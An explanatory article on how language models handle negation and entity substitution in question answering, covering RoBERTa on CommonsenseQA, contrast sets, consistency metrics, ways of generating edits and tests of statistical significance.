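# Negation and entity substitution in question answering: how language models fail, and how the failures are measured

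## The two failures, and what a correct answer should do

Negation and entity substitution are two small changes researchers make to a question to test how closely a language model follows its wording. Negation adds or removes a word such as "not". Entity substitution replaces one named thing or concept with another. Either change can alter the correct answer while leaving almost every other word in place, and language models often repeat their original answer.

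Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) give an example in *QA-GNN* that covers both failures: "If it is not used for hair, a round brush is an example of ..." The options include "hair brush" and "art supply". They tested the question on RoBERTa, a language model Facebook released in 2019, after training it further on questions of this type. Then they tried two edits, one removing "not" and the other replacing "hair" with "art".

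| Condition in the question | Correct answer | RoBERTa's answer |
|---|---|---|
| not used for hair (original) | art supply | hair brush (wrong) |
| used for hair ("not" dropped) | hair brush | hair brush (right) |
| not used for art (entity changed) | hair brush | hair brush (right) |

RoBERTa answered two of the three versions correctly, but a program that always printed "hair brush" would get the same score. Yasunaga and colleagues label both correct answers "just no change?", reasonably suspecting that RoBERTa may have got them right only because it ignored the edits. Their own model, which also reads a store of facts, answered all three correctly. The team picked this one question to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

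### How a fine-tuned model picks an answer

RoBERTa is a pretrained language model, which means it first learned to predict words in large amounts of text. It is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Like its predecessor BERT, it learned by filling in words hidden from passages, whereas GPT models learn by predicting the next word. Both methods teach the network a lot about which words tend to appear together, and "round brush" presumably tends to appear with "hair".

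Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as multiple-choice questions with known answers. The documentation of fairseq, the software library through which Facebook released RoBERTa, sets out the recipe. For a question with five options, the program builds five separate strings, each consisting of the question and one option. One of them pairs "Q: Where would I not want a fox?" with "A: hen house". The network converts each string into a vector, and a small extra layer converts the vector into a single score *s*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the five scores into probabilities:

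p(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₅)]

Training raises the probability of the correct option. At test time, the model picks the option with the highest score. A plain transformer is a model that does this from the text and its own weights, with no outside store of facts.

The word "not" can therefore change the answer only by changing which option scores highest. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two options, that "hair brush" scores 4.0 and "art supply" 2.5 when the question has no "not" in it. The model gives "hair brush" a probability of 82%. If adding "not" lowers the score of "hair brush" by one point, its probability drops to 62%, and the answer stays the same. So a model that repeats its answer may still have responded to the edit in the right direction, but too weakly to change the answer. The training recipe does little to correct this, because it rewards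 the right option for each question separately and never compares a question with its negated version unless somebody has put both in the training data.

### CommonsenseQA

The brush question comes from CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. The questions are based on ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores facts with entities as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges. For example, an edge labelled CapableOf runs from "gambler" to "lose money".

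Each set of questions in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) starts from one concept, such as "river", and three others linked to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowdworker wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only correct answer. The question for "bridge" is where one can stand on a river and watch water fall without getting wet. The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up. Because the wrong options are closely related to the right one, the questions are hard to answer by loose association. People scored 88.9%, and the best model at the time, BERT-large, scored 55.9%. Guessing would score 20%.

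Negation already looked difficult for BERT when Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 questions by type. BERT got 77.7% right where surface clues pointed to the answer, but 42.8% where the question involved a negation or an antonym, as in asking where to store a pillow case "that is not in use". Only 7% of the sample involved a negation or an antonym, so the lower figure rests on about three correct answers out of seven and is only a hint of a weakness.

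The paper reports 12,247 questions, but the release that later work uses has 12,102. The official split has 9,741 questions for training, 1,221 for development (choosing settings and comparing versions) and 1,140 for the final test. The organisers withhold the test answers and accept predictions only once every two weeks, which is impractical for anyone running many experiments. *KagNet* (2019), which introduced an early model combining BERT with ConceptNet, therefore set aside 1,241 of the training questions as a substitute test set. This "in-house" split leaves 8,500 questions for training and keeps the development set unchanged. Most comparisons between plain transformers and knowledge-graph models on this dataset use it.

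On the in-house split, Yasunaga and colleagues report 73.1% for plain RoBERTa on the development questions and 68.7% on the test questions. The example script in fairseq reaches 78.5% on the same 1,221 development questions. Facebook's team trained on the full official training set and chose its submission as the best of 100 trials on the development questions, which inflates the score. Still, the five-point gap between two copies of one model is useful to remember when two different models differ by less.

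### What a negation should change

In the simplest case, negation flips a yes/no answer. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) uses questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If a cowboy fell off a horse, it does not follow that he fell off a racehorse. Adding "not" to both sentences changes the answer from no to yes, because a cowboy who did *not* fall off a horse cannot have fallen off a racehorse.

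That works only if the negation applies to the relevant event. The word or word part that negates ("not", "never", "without", "un-") is the negation cue, and the part of the sentence it applies to is its scope. In another ScoNe example, the cowboy "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". The scope of "not" includes the fearing but not the fall, so he still fell and the answer goes back to no. Two cues can also cancel each other. If there is "no way" that the cowboy did not fall off a horse, then he fell. For sentences with up to two cues, She and colleagues' rule is to reverse the answer if exactly one cue has the relevant event in its scope.

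Yasunaga and colleagues have a second question that raises the same problem. It asks whether a reader of a very dry book may become "interested" or "bored", and the answer is "bored". Adding "not" before either "become" or "dry" changes the answer to "interested", and adding it in both places changes the answer back to "bored". RoBERTa chose "bored" for all four versions, so it was right on two.

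When a question asks for a name or a thing, negating it rules out an answer without supplying a new one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ask what is not the capital of Spain. "Madrid" is wrong, and any other city, such as "Paris", is correct. Strictly speaking, "a teapot" is also correct, so they check separately that the new answer is the same kind of thing as the old one. Multiple choice reduces this ambiguity, because the model has to choose among the remaining options and the question writer can make sure that only one of them fits.

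Sometimes a negation should not change the answer. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) gives the example *John didn't eat the steak with gusto*, which most likely still means that John ate meat, because the "not" applies to the gusto. Such cases are common enough to make a test unreliable. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight popular datasets and found few negations, and a model could often ignore those and still be right.

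A deliberate edit does not always change the answer, so someone has to work out the correct answer again for each edited item. In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite Wikipedia passages containing a negation and then answer the same questions again. Undoing the negation changed 77.7% of the answers, and shifting its scope changed 70.6%. In the remaining cases, the old answer was still correct, and a model that had only learned to switch answers whenever a "not" appears would get those wrong.

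### What a change of entity should change

Replacing a word is a mechanical operation, but the correct response depends on what the word was doing.

If the replaced entity is the one the question is about, the model generally needs a new answer. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Portugal instead of Spain, the answer must change from Madrid to Lisbon. Unlike negation, this requires knowing something about the new entity. A model that still answers "Madrid" might have overlooked the change, or it might not know the capital of Portugal, and we can't tell which from the repeated answer alone.

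A different standard applies when the question comes with a passage and the edit changes a fact in it. One CondaQA passage says that Sunni scholars trust narrators such as Aisha, whom Shia scholars reject. A crowdworker swapped the two groups. A model asked which scholars trust Aisha according to the edited passage should answer "Shia", even though the original passage was correct and the model probably learned the correct answer in training. This is a knowledge conflict, where the passage and the model's training support different answers. The model should follow the passage here because the task is to read it. A user who wanted to know about Islam would be better served by a warning that the passage is mistaken, so a fair test has to make clear whether the model should answer from the passage or correct it.

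Other edits change only a name. Most medicines have a brand name and a generic one, and a question about the drug has the same answer under either. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped the two in medical exam questions and saw accuracy fall by 1 to 10%. When the answer is itself one of the renamed things, it should appear under its new name. *You are grounded!* (2020) describes a test that exchanges two people's names within a short text. If the right answer was the person named first, it still is after the exchange, but that person now has the other name. A model that repeats the old name is therefore wrong, and a scorer who compares only the strings will penalize a model that correctly changes its answer.

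### Where the errors do harm

In medicine, missing a "no" can reverse a finding. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take both images and text by showing them chest X-rays and asking which finding is present. The options include the correct finding, such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), and its denial, "No consolidation". On 235 such questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, was right 31.5% of the time and chose the denial 153 times. GPT-4o chose it 25 times, and LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never did. The negation is in an option rather than the question, and the researchers deliberately included it in every set of options, but a model that chooses it is still making a clinical statement that contradicts the image.

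The same kind of error also occurs with text alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) includes a question on whether dry needling adds anything to physical therapy for chronic neck pain. According to the source text, it "provides no added benefit", but GPT-4o-mini answered yes. The model was right 31.6% of the time when the correct answer was "No".

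Drug names carry a similar risk of entity substitution because related drugs share endings, as ampicillin does with the other "-cillin" antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of 653 real drug names with nonsense to find which part a model relied on. For 206 of the names, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending to reach the right definition. The ending is a sensible basis for guessing what an unfamiliar drug is, but a poor one for telling apart drugs in the same family, and models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending.

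RoBERTa and other fine-tuned encoders (models that turn a text into vectors and scores instead of writing a reply) are no longer the leading systems, and most people now ask large general-purpose models that need no fine-tuning for each task. The older failure persists. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues still found production models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeating an answer when the question was negated.

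## Building a contrast set and scoring it

A single brush question can show that a model repeated its answer after an edit. Measuring how often this happens requires many questions, each with its own edits, and a scoring method that gives a low score to a model that ignores them. The usual tool is a contrast set, which is a test question together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure and applies it to ten existing datasets, five of them for question answering.

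### Why a high test score can mislead

Dataset makers usually split their questions at random into a training set and a test set, so the habits of the people who wrote the questions turn up in both. Gardner and colleagues give an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A model that never answers "follows" after seeing "cat" would lose almost no accuracy in training or on the test. DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage, has similar patterns. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and its questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage.

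Gardner and colleagues call these absences systematic gaps. Negation can easily be one of them. If only 20 of 1,000 test questions contain a "not" that matters, a model that ignores every "not" loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, which hardly anyone would notice. Editing existing questions works better than collecting another 1,000 from the same writers, because the new questions would have the same gaps. An edit leaves most of the wording in place, so a shortcut that worked on the original question still leads to the old answer, which is now wrong.

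### Writing and checking the edits

Building a contrast set starts with a list of the skills the dataset should test. For DROP, the list included adding a step to the calculation, reversing a word such as "shortest", and changing the order of events. The editors then pick questions from the existing test set, which keeps the topics and style the same, and change each one slightly, usually in a way that changes the answer.

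An example from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, changes the entity. Each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph, which in this case says that every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The answer to the original question, "Does the president live in the White House?", is yes. The answer to the edited question, "Did George Washington live in the White House?", is no. A model that only matches "live in the White House" to the paragraph would answer yes to both.

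Experts wrote these edits, usually the same people who had made the original dataset. Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to crowdworkers because the experts knew best what the dataset was for. A typical edit took one to three minutes, so one person could write 1,000 in about a week.

The editors also worked without checking each edit against a model. If an editor keeps rewriting a question until RoBERTa gets it wrong, the finished set will concentrate on RoBERTa's weaknesses, and RoBERTa will score lower on it than an equally good model that nobody targeted. Gardner and colleagues allow a model only for a handful of trial edits, to see which kinds are worth the time. Anyone using someone else's contrast set should find out whether its makers filtered it against a model, and test models from other families too.

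The next step is to check the answers, since an edit can easily make a question ambiguous. For the BoolQ set, one person wrote the edits and another verified them. A more demanding check is to have people answer the edited questions. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) collected three answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least two people agreed.

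An edited question with a clear answer may still be awkward or harder than the original, and human scores help show how much this matters. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 original questions and one edit of each, and nobody answered questions they had written. Their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a passage refers to, and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES, which asks readers to apply a passage about causes and effects to a new situation. The models' scores fell by about 15 points on each, so extra difficulty might explain nearly half of the drop on Quoref but only a fifth on ROPES. The team didn't report human scores for its other three question-answering datasets.

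Another useful control is an edit that changes the wording but not the answer. If a model fails on these edits as often as on negations, it has trouble with unfamiliar wording in general.

### Accuracy and consistency

Gardner and colleagues report a model's score on the originals, its score on the edits, and its consistency, which is the share of sets where the model answers every member correctly, including the original. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, write consistency as a formula:

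consistency = |{B ∈ 𝓑 : ŷ(x) = y(x) for every x in B}| / |𝓑|

Here 𝓑 is the collection of sets, and |𝓑| is the number of sets in it. B is one set, x is a question in B, y(x) is the correct answer and ŷ(x) is the model's answer.

When each set is a pair, with one original and one edit, the two accuracies limit how high or low consistency can be. Let *a* be the accuracy on originals and *b* the accuracy on edits. A pair counts only if the original is right, so consistency can't exceed *a*, and for the same reason it can't exceed *b*. For the lower limit, the original is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of the pairs and the edit is wrong in a share 1 − *b*. The errors do the most damage when they never fall in the same pair. They then spoil (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the pairs and leave *a* + *b* − 1. Since consistency can't be negative either,

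max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(a, b)

For example, a model tested on 100 pairs might answer 80% of the originals and 50% of the edits correctly. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly, depends on how the 20 wrong originals and 50 wrong edits overlap. If the errors fall in 70 different pairs, consistency is 30%. If every wrong original is paired with a wrong edit, consistency is 50%. If the errors are unrelated, we would expect about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

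Two models with identical accuracies can therefore differ by 20 points in consistency. But a more accurate model will usually be more consistent just because it makes fewer errors. Johnson and Marasović try to separate consistency from accuracy by comparing a model's consistency with what its accuracy would produce by chance. They take every way of distributing the same number of correct answers over the pairs and calculate the share whose consistency is no higher than the model's.

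In one of their invented cases with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency scores 93.0% on this measure, because chance would give it only about 42% consistency. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency scores 37.1%, because chance would give it about 56%, even though it is the better model to use. They also admit that the calculation assumes all questions are equally hard. In a real test, some pairs are easier than others, which raises consistency even if the model has no special ability to handle edits.

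### What guessing and ignoring the edit would score

If a model guesses at random among *k* options on every question, its accuracy is 1/*k* and its consistency on sets of *m* questions is (1/*k*)ᵐ.

| Options per question | Questions per set, with the original | Accuracy from guessing | Consistency from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes/no) | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 (yes/no) | 4 | 50% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 4% |
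| 5 | 3 | 20% | 0.8% |

Suppose that every edit changes the correct answer from yes to no or the reverse. A model that ignores the edits gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy over all the questions is 50%, and its consistency, the share of pairs with both answers right, is zero. This is true however well it does on the originals. If it gets 90% of those right, it gets 10% of the edited questions right. Random guessing also gives an average accuracy of 50%, but its average consistency is 25%. A consistency well below 25% is therefore a much clearer sign that a model ignores edits than an accuracy of 50%.

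A model that ignores the edits is sure to score zero only if every edit changes the answer. Some of CondaQA's edits leave the original answer correct, and a model that never reacted when a negation was undone could still get up to 22.3% of those pairs right. The simplest remedy is to score the edits that change the answer separately from those that don't, which also exposes a model that switches its answer whenever "not" appears.

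Larger sets are harder to get completely right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, and whose errors are independent, would be consistent on 81% of pairs, 66% of sets of four and 31% of sets of eleven. Two models' consistency scores are therefore comparable only when they are measured on sets of the same size.

### Results on five question-answering datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time. All the models were fine-tuned, but none had been trained on the contrast sets.

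| Dataset | Model | Originals | Edits | Drop | Consistency | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (arithmetic and sorting) | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0% | 623 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9% | 415 |
| ROPES (causes and effects) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6% | 974 |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0% | 70 |
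| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0% | 646 |

The rows use different measures: accuracy for BoolQ, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and F1 for DROP and Quoref. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. To compute consistency on DROP, Quoref and ROPES, the team counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8.

RoBERTa's consistency on MC-TACO was only 8%, mainly because it got few questions right at all. It scored 14% on the edits, so its consistency couldn't have been above 14%, and unrelated errors would have given about 5%. BoolQ's sets, by contrast, have almost five edits each on average, so unrelated errors would have left RoBERTa with roughly 17% of sets completely right. It got 59%, so its errors must have been concentrated in the same sets.

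The drops also depend on the kind of edit. In a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, MTMSN scored 67.5 where the edit added a step to the calculation, 53.2 where it reversed a meaning (the closest of the three to negation) and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. But edits that negated a claim lowered scores very little on PERSPECTRUM, one of the datasets outside question answering, where the task is to decide whether an argument supports or opposes the claim. One edit changed "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" RoBERTa went from 90.3% to 85.7%, with a consistency of 78.8%. So a fine-tuned model of 2020 could handle some negations quite well, at least when the task was to pick one of two labels.

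Larger models have improved on these results unevenly. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-T5-11B on the same contrast sets. Its consistency was much higher than the 2020 figures on Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO. On BoolQ and DROP, it did better than the 2020 models on the ordinary questions without a matching gain in consistency. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. On DROP's contrast set, Gill and colleagues measured a consistency of 53.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 35.5% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. MTMSN had scored 39.0% in 2020, but it specialised in DROP, while the newer models were given only three worked examples. Both newer models are now nearly two years old.

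Test questions that end up in training data make such comparisons harder to trust. These contrast sets have been public since 2020, and the original questions for longer. If a model has memorized only the originals, its score on them goes up while it keeps giving the old answers to the edited versions. The wider gap then looks like a failure to read the edit. If it has memorized the edits as well, both scores go up and a real weakness may not show in the results. Flan-T5's training included the training questions (not the test questions) of all five datasets, so some of its gain may come from practice with the format. The best check is to write new edits, keep them private, and see whether a model does worse on them than on published edits of the same kind.

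### Edits by crowdworkers, rules and language models

Experts write edits slowly, and few datasets have their original creators available for another week of work, so crowdworkers are the obvious substitute. Crowdworkers wrote the edits for CondaQA, and some interpreted their instructions loosely. Gill and colleagues asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing to judge a small sample of these edits against the definitions. The judges accepted 90.3% of the edits meant to undo a negation, but only 61.3% of those meant to shift its scope. The judges were strict, and Gill and colleagues considered many of the rejected edits acceptable.

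Simple rules can produce any number of edits, but the edits often don't make sense. A model's "error" on an invalid edit isn't evidence of a weakness. TextFooler, a program that attacks a particular model, replaces important words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer, although the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. A member of Gupta's team checked a sample of TextFooler's edits to sentence-pair questions and found that 35% were invalid, often because the swapped word had made the text incomprehensible or ambiguous between two labels.

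Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2022), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, apply rules to the steps needed to answer a question instead of to its words. One of their examples involves a negation and concerns two groups of plants: "Can Stenocereus and Pachypodium both include tree like plants?" Their program handles it in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model breaks the question into parts: whether Stenocereus includes treelike plants, whether Pachypodium does, and whether both statements are true.
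2. A rule changes the last part from "both are true" to "both are false".
3. Another fine-tuned model turns the altered parts back into a question: "Do neither Stenocereus nor Pachypodium include tree like plants?"
4. The program works out the new answer. If the answer to the original was yes, both groups include treelike plants, so the new answer must be no.

The last step works only if the original answer was yes. If it was no, either one group includes treelike plants or neither does, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases. For several other kinds of edit, the program instead uses a RoBERTa model that reads the passage and answers the parts one at a time, which can introduce errors.

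The program produced 61,231 edited questions from DROP, 8,488 from HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs) and 2,450 from IIRC (questions that need information from linked pages). It produced at least one usable edit for 63.5%, 70.2% and 45.1% of the original questions, respectively. About 92% of the DROP edits came from a single rule, which turns a question about a number into a yes/no comparison. Very few of the edits involve negation, since the "neither" rule produced only 127 for HotpotQA and one for IIRC.

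Three crowdworkers judged each question in a sample, and a majority accepted 85% of the questions from DROP, 89% from HotpotQA and 90.3% from IIRC. Quality varied a lot by rule. The crowdworkers accepted 97.6% of the "neither" questions from HotpotQA, but only 55.1% of the DROP questions where the rule had changed the type of the final step. Judging a question took a median of 31 seconds, far less than writing one, so it makes sense to generate edits by rule and have people remove the bad ones.

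Geva and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models on each dataset. F1 was 13 to 36 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. They summarize consistency as under 40%, but their full results range from 5.1% to 43.1%, with two of the six models just above 40%. Invalid edits account for only a small part of the drop in F1. One BERT-based model scored 82.2 on HotpotQA's original questions, 58.1 on edits that people had approved, and 54.5 on a sample with the same mix of edits but no human check. The low consistency on DROP is harder to interpret because its sets contain 11 questions on average.

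The method also can't edit questions that take only one step, such as "Where was Barack Obama born?", so it can't produce many of the simplest tests of entity substitution.

More generally, an editing method may leave patterns in its questions that models learn instead of the intended skill. Geva and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added generated edits to the training data. One model's consistency on the generated DROP contrast sets rose from 35.7% to 48.9%, but its F1 on the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand for the same dataset rose only from 60.4 to 61.1. The model seems to have improved mainly on the kinds of question the program generates. A result on generated edits is therefore much more convincing if it also holds on edits made another way.

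Language models can also write the edits, but their edits also leave patterns that a model can exploit. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that every original option becomes wrong, and add "None of the above" as the correct answer. A model that always picks "None of the above" would pass this test without reading the questions. Adding the same option to the unedited questions, where it is wrong, would fix that.

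Gill and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's edits with the human edits in CondaQA and DROP. When they used the instructions written for crowdworkers as prompts, none of the first 16 attempts to shift the scope of a negation was valid. After ten rounds of revising the prompts, 88.6% of 114 scope edits and 98.2% of the edits that undid a negation were valid. The same judges who had been strict with CondaQA's human edits mostly liked the generated ones at least as much.

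The generated questions tended to be easier, however. On DROP, all five models tested were more consistent on the generated sets than on the human ones, with GPT-4o going from 34% to 60%, and on CondaQA three of the five were more consistent. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words against 27. Gill and colleagues add that generated sets rank models differently, since Llama-3.3-70B came first on the human CondaQA sets with 51.2% and last on the generated ones with 36.4%. That claim is weaker, because each figure is based on fewer than 50 sets and the result depends on how they asked the questions. In the main experiment, each model answered questions about all versions of a passage in a single chat. With a separate chat for each version, Llama scored about 28% on the human sets and 27% on the generated ones.

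Each version in a contrast set should get its own chat, unless the test is about comparing texts. When versions share a chat, the model can use the differences between them as a clue, which a user asking a single question wouldn't provide. On CondaQA's full development set, Llama's consistency fell from 48.5% with a shared chat to 36.2% with separate chats.

One easy check for such traces is to remove the question and give the model only the answer options. If it still beats guessing, the options themselves contain clues to the answer. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) addresses this shortcut, and uses graph mining to extract its contrast set from existing questions, which avoids adding patterns from a model that generates text. Editors can also balance the direction of their changes. In a contrast set for grammar, Gardner and colleagues started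 from one sentence structure in 75 cases and from the opposite structure in the other 75. For negation, this would mean adding "not" to half of the originals and removing it from the other half, so that the presence of "not" doesn't reveal which question is the edit.

### Telling a real difference from noise

A contrast set is a sample of all the questions somebody could have written, and another sample would give a different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is

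SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains for language models. BoolQ's 59.0% consistency comes from 70 sets, so its standard error is 5.9 points and the interval runs from about 47% to 71%. MC-TACO's 8.0% comes from 646 sets and has a standard error of only 1.1 points.

The usual standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but edits of one question aren't, and neither are different questions about one passage. When Miller grouped DROP questions by passage and recomputed the standard error for a model, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Consistency avoids part of this problem because each contrast set contributes only one result, but sets that share a passage still need grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)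 applies the same principle by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Many evaluations report none, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such tests.

To compare two models on the same questions, it helps to look at where they disagree. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't tell us which is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is like a coin toss, as likely to favour one model as the other. The exact sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test, works out how surprising the observed split would be. With *d* disagreements, of which the less successful model wins *m*,

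p-value = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m)] / 2ᵈ

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *d*. (If the split is exactly even, the p-value is 1.) Here are two invented comparisons on 100 contrast sets, where "right" means that a model answered the whole set correctly:

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 48 | 51 |
| Only model A right | 12 | 9 |
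| Only model B right | 4 | 1 |
| Neither right | 36 | 39 |
| Consistency of A and B | 60% and 52% | 60% and 52% |
| p-value | 0.077 | 0.021 |

In the first comparison, the sum is 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820)/65,536 = 0.077. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the difference could be noise. In the second, the sum is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024 = 0.021, which meets the standard. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 7 points for the 8-point gap, and neither difference would be significant. Researchers have good reason to publish a model's answers to each question, because the consistencies are identical in both comparisons and readers couldn't tell the two apart from the percentages alone.

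Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the more common, approximate form of McNemar's test, which divides the squared difference between the two disagreement counts by their sum. For the first comparison, this gives (12 − 4)²/16 = 4.0, with a p-value of 0.046. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the approximation, but not under the exact test. With only a few dozen disagreements, the exact test is safer and takes no more effort.

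A test can also be too small to detect a real difference. Card and colleagues estimated that, to have an 80% chance of a significant result, a new model would have to beat the leading one by about 5.3 points on a test with 147 items and about 1.6 points on one with 1,725. In Miller's example, which assumes less accurate models, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 independent questions. Of the five contrast sets for question answering, only the one for ROPES has that many sets. BoolQ's has 70, so failing to find a difference on it would be very weak evidence that there is none.

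The sign test accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can also give different answers to the same question, and *evalci* warns that two runs of one model may differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging. Fine-tuned models also vary because retraining them from a different random starting point produces a somewhat different model. When Geva and colleagues trained several copies of one model on IIRC, its consistency on the generated sets was 24.3%, plus or minus 5.3 points. Showing that one design is better than another, and not just that one trained copy beat another, therefore requires testing several copies of each.

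## Testing for negation

Researchers who add a negation to a test question have to decide where it goes, which cue expresses it, what its scope is and how it should affect the correct answer. They have made these choices very differently, and some also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which can change the score considerably. Results on negation are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each test worked.

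### Where the negation goes

A test can put the negation in the passage, the question or an answer option. If it is in the passage, the model has to work out what follows from a negated statement, and the question may contain no negation. If it is in the question, the model has to find the fact that would answer the question without the negation, then rule it out. If it is in an option, like "No consolidation" in the chest X-ray test, the model has to compare statements that may differ by a single word.

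How negation changes the correct answer depends on the question format. A relevant negation reverses the answer to a yes/no question and rules out one answer to an open question. In multiple choice, if one of *k* options is correct for the positive question, the other *k* − 1 are correct for the negated question, so both questions can have a single correct answer only when there are two options. With four options, random guessing gets 25% of the positive questions right and 75% of the negated ones, so a model that scores 60% on the negated questions is doing worse than chance.

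### Which cue to use

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) distinguishes single-word cues ("not", "never"), affixal cues (the "un-" in "unlucky") and multi-word cues ("a lack of", "instead of"). Many tests use only "not". Ravichander and colleagues compared their dataset, CondaQA, with four earlier negation datasets. Three of the earlier datasets have a single cue and the fourth has 66, while CondaQA has 219, including "avoid", "nobody" and "lest".

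Replacing one negation cue with another can change a sentence's meaning. Someone who feels neutral is not happy, but isn't unhappy either. "Not alive" and "dead" are closer to interchangeable, because there is no state between alive and dead. A tester who replaces "not" with a prefix throughout a dataset therefore has to recheck each answer.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) splits CondaQA's test questions by cue type. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, got 56.4% right with affixal cues, 60.5% with single-word cues and 67.5% with multi-word cues. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on CondaQA, got 51.3% with affixal cues and did best on single-word cues, at 57.2%. Both models did worst on affixal cues, but each cue type comes with its own passages and questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the cue. A cleaner test would express the same negation in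 several ways and keep everything else fixed.

### What the negation applies to

So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, designed a test specifically about scope. Each item gives a sentence and four options, and the model has to pick the one that negates the whole sentence. So and colleagues call this the standard negation. The other options are a local negation, which negates only a subordinate part or one of several joined clauses, a contradiction without an explicit negation, and a paraphrase. In this example, the local negation is their own, and the other options follow their definitions:

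| Option | "The man who owns the car is my neighbour" becomes | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The man who owns the car is not my neighbour | Exact opposite |
| Local negation | The man who does not own the car is my neighbour | Negates only the description of the man |
| Contradiction | The man who owns the car lives in another city | Cannot be true together with the original, but both can be false |
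| Paraphrase | My neighbour is the man who owns the car | Same meaning |

The first two options contain the same "not", so a model can't find the answer just by looking for a cue. For sentences with several clauses, So and colleagues define the correct negation by rules from logic:

- Neg(P and Q) = Neg(P) or Neg(Q)
- Neg(P or Q) = Neg(P) and Neg(Q)
- Neg(if P, then Q) = P and Neg(Q)

The team wrote the standard and local negations by hand because language models kept producing local negations when asked for standard ones. A language model drafted the contradictions and paraphrases, which the team then revised. The test has 1,261 items.

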